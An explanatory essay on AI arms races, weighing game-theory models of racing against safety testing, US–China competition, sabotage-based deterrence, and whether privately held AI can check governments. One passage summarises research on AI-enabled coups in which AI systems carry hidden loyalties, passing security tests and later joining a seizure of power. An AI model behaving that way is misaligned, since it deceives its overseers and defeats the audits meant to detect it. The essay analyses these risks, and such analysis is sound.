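# Can civilian-held AI offset state power, and what does an AI arms race do to safety?

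## What is an AI arms race, and who takes part?

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up a capability mainly because each fears the other will have more of it. The phrase comes from the history of navies and nuclear missiles, but for the past decade researchers, officials and journalists have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Two arguments about AI depend on what the phrase means and who is racing. The first is that rivals hurrying to build powerful AI, whether companies or states, give safety less time and care than they themselves would like. The second is that powerful AI should be in many private hands, so that no government can use it unchecked. Critics answer that this also puts dangerous capability in many hands. Both arguments apply when a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, because this spreads power among citizens but also gives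 rivals access to the model.

### Arms races and technology races

Political scientists often use the term more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 test, which counts a rivalry as an arms race only if states of roughly comparable strength raise military spending abnormally fast, and do so in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. By his figures, military spending normally grew 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10 per cent and could reach 20 or 25. The rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic case. Military AI did not meet this test in 2020, when Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research on AI at about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

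That estimate is six years old, and even then private companies made most of the investment in AI, so it is weak evidence now. The paper's other objection is less dated. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and a country can gain military power from it without putting it in weapons. Industrialisation gave countries military power in the same way. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing output and China 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

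Companies in a commercial technology race compete for profit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, an essay from a foreign-policy think tank, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of who is ahead in AI. A firm that comes second in a market can still profit, but a state that comes second in armaments may fear for its survival. This distinction weakens once people believe that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could dominate everyone else, because coming second would then look more like a military defeat.

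Specialists don't agree on what an AI arms race is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses "race" in several senses, and its editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. For questions about safety, the looser meaning, a build-up driven by fear of a rival's lead, is more useful because that fear gives developers a reason to hurry, whatever the level of defence spending.

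### The security dilemma

Fear can start an arms race even between states that would both prefer to leave things as they are. Jervis (1978) gave the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Much of what a state does for its own safety makes other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep shipping lanes open could also raid coasts and cut Germany off from its colonies.

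*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, explains that a rival's insecurity becomes a problem when the rival responds to it. The insecurity is not a loss in itself and may even deter an attack, but the response can leave both sides poorer with the balance of power between them unchanged, or facing a form of war that is worse for both.

AI makes the dilemma harder to manage because it is difficult to measure. Planes and missiles can be hard to find, but an inspector who finds them can count them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is hard to count this way and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

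Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma was the fear of holding back while the other side does not. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the country could survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates replied that if the Soviets built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Claims that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world make restraint seem more dangerous in the same way.

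### A race as a two-by-two game

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, illustrates this reasoning. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would be otherwise no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build.

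Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each test a new model fully or rush it out. A two-by-two table shows the four possible outcomes. Each developer ranks them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and each cell gives A's rank, then B's.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A rushes** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both developers test, A can move from its second-best outcome to its best by rushing. That leaves B with its worst outcome, so B does better by rushing too. Once both rush, a developer who went back to testing alone would drop from rank 3 to rank 4, so neither switches. Both rushing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. It is the only equilibrium in this game, known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both developers prefer the outcome in which both test.

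If we swap ranks 1 and 2, each developer would rather see both test than win by rushing, perhaps because it fears an accident. This is the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Testing by both is now a Nash equilibrium, because a developer who switches to rushing does worse. Rushing by both is still an equilibrium, because a developer who expects the other to rush does best to rush. So although both developers prefer the outcome where both test, each also has to trust the other to test.

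How rivals can come to cooperate therefore depends on which game they are in. Credible reassurance may be enough in a Stag Hunt, but it is worthless in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because each side would break its word. For that case, Jervis proposes either changing the payoffs, so that cheating gains less or being cheated does less harm, or having the parties interact repeatedly, so that a cheater loses later cooperation.

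### Safety investment and security investment

Full testing in the table is a safety investment, meaning the time, staff and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) that a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to make a system less likely to cause harm. Security investment is the effort a developer makes to stop anyone from stealing or sabotaging its models and methods. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. Its model can be well protected from theft but still fail dangerously in use, or it can be carefully tested but then stolen by someone who removes its safeguards.

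Competition can affect safety and security differently. Security protects a lead, so even a developer who cares only about winning has some reason to pay for it, while much of the benefit of safety goes to outsiders. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, nevertheless argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on both. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national responsibility rather than a business decision for each firm.

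However, a shortcut on safety does not prove a race. While developing the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, the American military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Investigators blamed schedule pressure, and the programme manager mentioned a funding deadline.

### Three contests

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races. One is between companies, which compete for customers, investors and a few hundred elite engineers. He counts around five companies in this race, and at most a dozen. The other is between the United States and China, and American officials speak of it openly. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well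 as people can. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", as Lawfare reported. Whether China is running the same race is disputed.

The race between AI companies and the race between the United States and China intensify each other. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by a co-founder of OpenAI, argues against AI rules on the ground that they would help China overtake the United States. Ferguson thinks an easing of tensions between the two countries would let the companies behave better.

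Inside each country, the government also competes with its citizens and companies over who may use AI, for what, and who can stop them. Nobody wins this contest by finishing first. A single company can be in all three contests at once. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and American officials count both as assets against China. Yet Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that limiting access to America's best models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the global race.

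### Who builds frontier AI, and how states get it

Companies build nearly all frontier models, which are the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. No public count covers exactly that group, but the list of notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes close. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, and universities alone produced one. American developers made 50 and Chinese developers made 30.

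Companies also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Chip purchases backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of those chips too.

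A state that wants frontier AI therefore usually goes to a company, and the simplest way to get it is to buy it. In July 2025 the Pentagon brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The terms of such deals are not always public. Biddle's outlet had to sue for the records he used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

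A state can use regulation to gain access to AI models or to influence who else gets it. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of powerful new models. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On the day of the signing Ferguson wrote that neither AI race was "in any meaningful sense regulated." That was out of date by July, when the government had to approve the lists of outsiders who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, according to a CNBC story cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House still called participation voluntary. By October *The Many Open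 Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described what was in effect a licensing system, with rules that the administration had not published.

Governments can also compel AI companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act began as a law for mobilising American industry in wartime, but presidents of both parties have since stretched it into a general economic tool, which Grabow criticises in *The Defense Production Act* (2026). The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). More recently, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls in an interview with The Information (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

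A state could instead build its own frontier model, as the congressional commission proposed. It would need chips and engineers that companies now hold.

### How civilians hold AI, and what others can take away

Civilian-held AI is AI controlled by people or organizations outside the state. The term covers both a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a student with a laptop, though their positions have little in common.

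The owners of a frontier laboratory have the most control, because they decide what to train and whom to serve, and can keep their best model to themselves. But a laboratory that rents its compute depends on the company that supplies it, and the events of 2026 show that a government can halt a release or choose the customers. The government need not explain its decisions either. When the US government restored access to Mythos for selected organisations, the German broadcaster DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them.

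Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some licences forbid commercial use or set other conditions. The publisher can stop issuing new versions but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A government can ban distribution or restrict chip sales, but it still has to find existing copies one by one. Hardware is the weak point, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than a household owns, and officials can pressure the suppliers who rent it out.

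Most people have only hosted access, meaning they use a model that runs on its owner's servers. The owner can log what they type, limit what they ask for or cut them off, and a government can order the owner to do any of this. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its customers had no copy they could keep running. Hosting is also the most common arrangement for new models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to the owner's servers. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common release method.

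### What "offsetting state power" could mean

People who say that civilian-held AI can offset state power may be making a modest claim or a much stronger one, and evidence for the modest claim does not support the stronger one.

The most modest version of the claim is that AI can help people keep their private lives and organising out of the state's reach. Someone who translates letters or plans a meeting with an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no company log for officials to demand. The model can be weaker than the state's own, but it must be good enough for the job and out of official hands, which rules out most hosted access.

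A bolder claim is that civilian-held AI makes it harder for a state to abuse its power. Journalists could search thousands of public records for signs of unlawful conduct, and defendants could answer charges they could not otherwise afford to fight. A company could refuse to supply a tool for mass surveillance. The state would still be stronger, but abusing its power would take more time and money and attract more publicity. Much of this works only where courts and newspapers still function.

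Compute is so concentrated that ordinary citizens are nowhere near matching the state's force, which is the boldest claim made for civilian-held AI. If anyone outside government could attempt it, it would be a handful of companies. Civilians with enough power to threaten a government could also threaten everyone else. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI would free nuclear-armed states from the threat of annihilation by one another. He worries more that it could enable individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

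## Is there a race to advanced AI between states, and would winning it pay?

### The case for getting there first

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China. He expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject his conclusion but set out the four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, a country that controlled it alone could dominate all the others, everyone else's safety would then depend on which country that was, and at least one rival is racing or will start. A state that accepts all four should try to build AGI first, even if it would prefer that nobody tried.

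A country with AGI could run vast numbers of AI workers, speed up its research and industry, and turn its economic lead into better weapons. If AI systems also took over AI research, each generation could build a better one in less time. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it might turn a lead of a few months into a gap no rival could close.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger of losing control of such systems. He thought a lead would help, because the leading country could use some of its extra time to make its AI safe, while a country level with its rival could not pause without falling behind. Other supporters of racing argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, needs powerful systems to study and to assist with the research. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research.

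The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits." This is a smaller prize than the one Aschenbrenner describes. It may justify building power stations and data centres, but it hardly justifies risking a catastrophe. Yet Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which makes sense only if coming second would be a disaster.

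### When racing is the best reply

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, model this reasoning as a game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

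The winner receives a payoff *A*. The other country receives *B*, which is also positive because that country eventually uses the technology too. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

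Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. The table gives each country's expected payoff, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2 keeps a normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps a normal pace** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

A country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of a payoff of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of 20. Its expected payoff is 84, or 74 after the cost of accelerating, which is more than the 60 it would get if both countries held back. If its rival accelerates, accelerating too yields 50 instead of 26. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each when they could have had 60.

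The general condition for it is

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The first bracket is how much a country improves its chance of winning by accelerating alone, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. With these numbers the left side is 24. If *c* were 40 instead of 10, the dilemma would become a Stag Hunt. Accelerating alone would yield only 44, so if both countries were holding back, neither would want to accelerate. But both accelerating would still be an equilibrium, since a country that held back alone would get −4 instead of 20.

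In both versions, the best reply to a rival who accelerates is to accelerate too. This result assumes that one country's acceleration already causes the whole cost, so a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. Suppose instead that *c* is 10 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do. Each country would then get 20 if both raced, but a country facing a racing rival would get 26 by holding back. A cautious state should therefore race against a racing rival only if its own acceleration adds little to the risk.

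Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI able to arrive in any round and both countries earning something from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose that the numbers in the table apply and each country chooses its pace once and for all. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, neither country gains by breaking a shared restraint as long as restraint earns it about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn it 14 more per round. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to maintain, even if the belief is false. Countries can also deter each other from cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but only if they can detect cheating.

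A country can't use the model to decide whether to race, because nobody has measured *A*, *B*, *c* or *x*. The model also gives both countries the same payoffs and view of the risks. But it helps show what the critics dispute. Some think winning is worth less than race advocates suppose, others that haste does little to secure a lead, and others that the harm is far greater.

### Would a lead be decisive?

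Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination may depend on how far ahead a country is, rather than on whether it reaches some threshold first. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Even a large lead in software would take time to become military power, because the country would still have to manufacture large numbers of drones and other weapons.

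In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need either to destroy all the rival's weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. Destroying them would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and economic growth from AGI would not change that.

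This is a strong argument against the idea that the United States or China could soon conquer the other. It is less reassuring for the many countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also admits that he doesn't know what a state could do against an AI able to brainwash or extort its leaders, but he doubts that it is useful to plan around powers nobody can define. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of.

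An intelligence explosion is the best reason to think a small lead could become decisive, but it also makes the winner less likely to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its own AI, and that control is hardest when systems improve very fast.

Coming second might also hurt less if countries prepared for it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying entirely on arriving first. In the RAND model this would raise *B*, and a government can work on that without its rival's consent.

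### Can a country keep its lead?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the word "race" misdescribes competition in AI in two ways. The competition has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. Knowledge about AI also leaks so easily that a country which hurries ahead may help its rivals advance too.

They give several examples of the second point. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach was possible, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and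 MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Theft could erase a lead even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level could withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. They thought reaching the top levels would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

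These examples weaken the case for haste. If rushing alone raised the chance of winning only from 50 to 60 per cent, the left side of the RAND condition would fall from 24 to 8, below the cost of 10, and the Prisoner's Dilemma would disappear. The same leaks undermine Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety, because a country four months ahead can spend at most four months on extra safety work.

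But not all leads vanish so quickly. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how. AI also depends on chips and power, so export controls could slow a rival even after it had learned the methods. And four months may not always be a short time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either country could pull decisively ahead, since the two were probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that fully automated AI research could widen the gap. Late in 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the leading American models, so whether either country can pull decisively ahead is not yet settled.

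The objection that the race has no finish line is weaker. It fits ordinary military competition, but superintelligence is the kind of finish line Aschenbrenner had in mind, and Arbel and Tokson accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous. They answer that building it before anyone can align it would be reckless, which is an argument about the danger of racing rather than the lack of a finish line.

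### Do race advocates understate the risks?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that they do, partly because advocates treat alignment as the main problem. An aligned AGI would still do what its owner wanted, and the owner might want to rule the world. A rival might start a war to prevent that. Rapid change could also overwhelm institutions one after another, or lead people to gradually hand control to AI systems. Treaties and laws against these dangers take time, and better AI can only speed them up so much.

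To the claim that safety research needs powerful AI, they reply that faster development also leaves less time to use it. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before a more capable one arrives. Many safety tests also help only if the developer is free to stop when a model fails, and a race makes stopping harder.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their own payoff table to show how this changes the incentives. In the race advocates' version, a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. They cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the lead may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

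This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with their revised numbers a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that feared its rival might race would therefore race too. However, they deduct the dangers only when both countries race. A country that raced alone would also risk losing control of its AI. If that risk pushed its payoff below 3, holding back would be the better reply to a rival that held back, as in the Stag Hunt.

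### Is China racing, and does race talk make it more likely?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that no state is certain to race, and that rivals are more likely to race once one state starts. China's intentions therefore matter a great deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, finds that the story that China is racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in the public evidence about its investment. Abraham and colleagues also cite signs that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

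Other evidence supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Washington believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, it would presumably not let its rival buy the chips to build it. Still, China could be keeping a programme secret, or could start one later. Rendall and colleagues limit their judgment to what China says and does in public, and cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people there were starting to talk about superintelligence. The distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies want to catch up, but they do not show what the Chinese government would do with superintelligence.

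Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself do harm by encouraging developers to cut corners and making conflict more likely. Arbel and Tokson add that such talk can set off a security dilemma, in which China's response to American investment seems to confirm that a race was already under way.

The damage from race talk depends on which game the countries are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they would race anyway, but in a Stag Hunt President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could help push both into racing. Race talk can also turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma by convincing leaders that the prize is larger than they had thought. The mechanism is plausible, but these critics do not point to a Chinese decision that American race talk demonstrably caused.

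### Would a rival let anyone win?

If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the others would have strong reason to stop any country from getting it first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their *Superintelligence Strategy* on this point. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this would deter each state from trying.

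This works only if rivals can see dangerous progress and interrupt it before superintelligence exists, as explained in *Refining MAIM* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The main objection is that rivals may not see it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows. A large data centre is visible from above, but new algorithms and the purpose of the work inside are not. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

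Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat could become more dangerous as defences improve. If companies secured their systems against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could attack only with missiles, and a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. Better algorithms and chips may also eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious targets. They conclude that deterrence might slow AI down for a while but probably not for good.

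Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power taking that risk while superintelligence is only a theory and a rival's work looks harmless. They think it would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Because leaders would be acting on beliefs that might be wrong, Sarah Kreps sees the long period of uncertainty before AGI as the greatest danger, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. But rivals who fear losing a race have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

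Sabotage can weaken the case for racing even if it isn't certain. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to reach superintelligence, pause to make it safe, and then persuade or force China to accept its terms. The pause would give China time to catch up, steal the model or attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

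### What would have to be true

A state that wants to race against a rival that is holding back has to believe that winning is worth far more than coming second, even against a nuclear-armed country. It also has to believe that hurrying would greatly improve its chance of winning, despite leaks, theft and sabotage, and that the expected gain outweighs the added danger. If the rival is already racing, the state can accept more danger, but only if joining in would not make a catastrophe much more likely.

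The assumptions behind the case for racing are hard to believe together. The faster AI can improve itself, the more a short lead is worth, but the less time the leader has to make its system safe and the more reason its rivals have to attack. Slower progress gives everyone more time, but it lets rivals catch up. The case for racing is strongest if AI improves fast enough to give one country a lead its rivals can't close, but slowly enough for that country to keep control of its system, and if its rivals notice too late to stop it.

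## Why might AI in private hands check a government?

A government that controlled the most capable AI could use it against its own citizens as well as rival states. Many people who want AI in private hands fear its use against citizens more than they fear losing an AI race. Their case, which we can call the levelling argument, has four steps.

1. Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate.
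2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work.
3. A government or company with a monopoly on such AI would therefore escape a check that has restrained earlier rulers.
4. If many people outside the state also had AI, they could restore a check.

It is possible to accept that a monopoly would be dangerous and still doubt that wide access is the cure.

### Replacing the people rulers depend on

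In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. People planning a coup have always had to win over many others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without that support, even in established democracies.

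They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later join a coup. Senior officials could also keep sole access to an AI that is better than any human at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gather power until they could take over.

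A government that depends on its citizens' taxes also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI did most of the work, the government could collect its revenue from a few owners of data centres, much as some rulers rely on oil revenue.

Rulers depend on other people, but this is a weak check, and many dictators have found all the willing soldiers they needed. The claim that AI could replace those people is a forecast. A state would need robots to control the streets as well as software to run its ministries, and officials and soldiers could object during the transition. But a ruler would not have to replace everyone, since one who needs a thousand loyal people instead of a hundred thousand can choose them more carefully.

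Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several independent parties and to audit those systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. They do not conclude that everyone should have powerful AI. Giving a parliament and courts their own access would also break a government's monopoly, without anyone publishing a model. Wide access might not help against a hidden loyalty, because every copy of the model could carry it, although open weights would let more outsiders look for it.

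### Why not trust one careful owner?

Another option is to let a trustworthy government, company or AI hold the power on everyone's behalf. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, rejects this in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He writes that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, even though not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. He wants no one, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence.

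Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real. But he points out that governments have used real threats to take away freedoms before. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He also doubts that a central authority would hand power back later, since revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes.

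Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to a single owner for a different reason. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that people's values conflict, so one superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone, even if it were well meant.

These are good reasons to avoid a single owner, but they do not show how many owners are enough. The American constitution divides power among a president, Congress, the courts and the states, and does not require every citizen to be equally powerful. Barak opposes leaving advanced AI to the government and a few laboratories, yet he sees that the technology is moving towards that outcome. Computers spread in the 1970s because they became small and cheap enough for people to own, whereas AI has improved by using ever larger data centres.

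### Deterrence, as with guns

The US Constitution's Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms, and many of its supporters see armed citizens as a deterrent to tyranny. Some technologists would extend the idea to AI. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the chip start-up Extropic and promotes faster technological progress, discussed a "Second Amendment for AI" in a 2024 interview, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. He wants to keep AGI beyond the control of any single company or government. The gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense argues in *OSD 384* that "dangerous technology should be decentralized" and that its benefits will counter its harms.

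In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Boyle (2025), a partner at the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls technology "the enforcement layer for our rights". However, most of her examples concern the strength of the American state. She praises the Californian companies that built radar jammers and missiles, recalls that the Defense Department bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965, and urges the industry to keep serving the national interest. These examples support arming the United States against foreign enemies, and a government armed this way is harder for its own citizens to deter.

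To deter a government, citizens would have to convince officials that repression would hurt them more than it helped them. A chatbot on a laptop could not do that, so citizens would need AI that could control weapons or break into the state's computers. People with such AI could also attack hospitals, banks and one another. Citizens might not have to match the state's strength. North Korea deters far stronger countries, but it does so with nuclear weapons, and a private group would need something comparably destructive to do the same. The government could also use its own AI to find such a group early, and the public would probably support a crackdown.

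A weaker form of deterrence is more plausible. Citizens who could not defeat an army might still make repression slow and expensive. To do that, they need ways to act together more than they need weapons.

### Private planning and organising

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude, her government can ask the company for what she typed, or a spy or dishonest employee can steal it. Hosted models also usually require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she avoids all these problems.

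Gladstein works for the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing software or contacting people. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), he dates the turning point to January 2026, when OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent, became popular. He says work that used to take activists weeks and cost ten thousand dollars can now be done in hours for ten or a hundred. Activists have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

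These reports come from an advocate whose own foundation has helped the people he describes, and he does not compare them with activists who lacked the tools. Still, the examples are concrete, and a small organisation with little money could plausibly gain a lot from cheap programming help.

It is less clear how much of this work is private. OpenClaw can run on hosted models as well as local ones, and Gladstein describes AI that runs entirely on the user's own device as "still in the early stages". He concedes that phone-sized models "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need." Better open-weight models exist, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber skills. But some of them need specialised hardware.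 For now, many dissidents have to use a weaker model to keep their data private, because a stronger one might expose it.

Zuckerberg promises a way around this choice. He says people should be able to use a hosted agent in a fully private mode, similar to WhatsApp's encryption, so that even Meta could not see their information. If this worked, it would protect the dissident's plans from a government that demanded them from Meta. But Meta could still withdraw the service, and the government could still block it.

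Even planning a protest in perfect privacy would not keep it secret. Organisers have to tell people where to meet, and the police may have an informer in the group or spyware on someone's phone.

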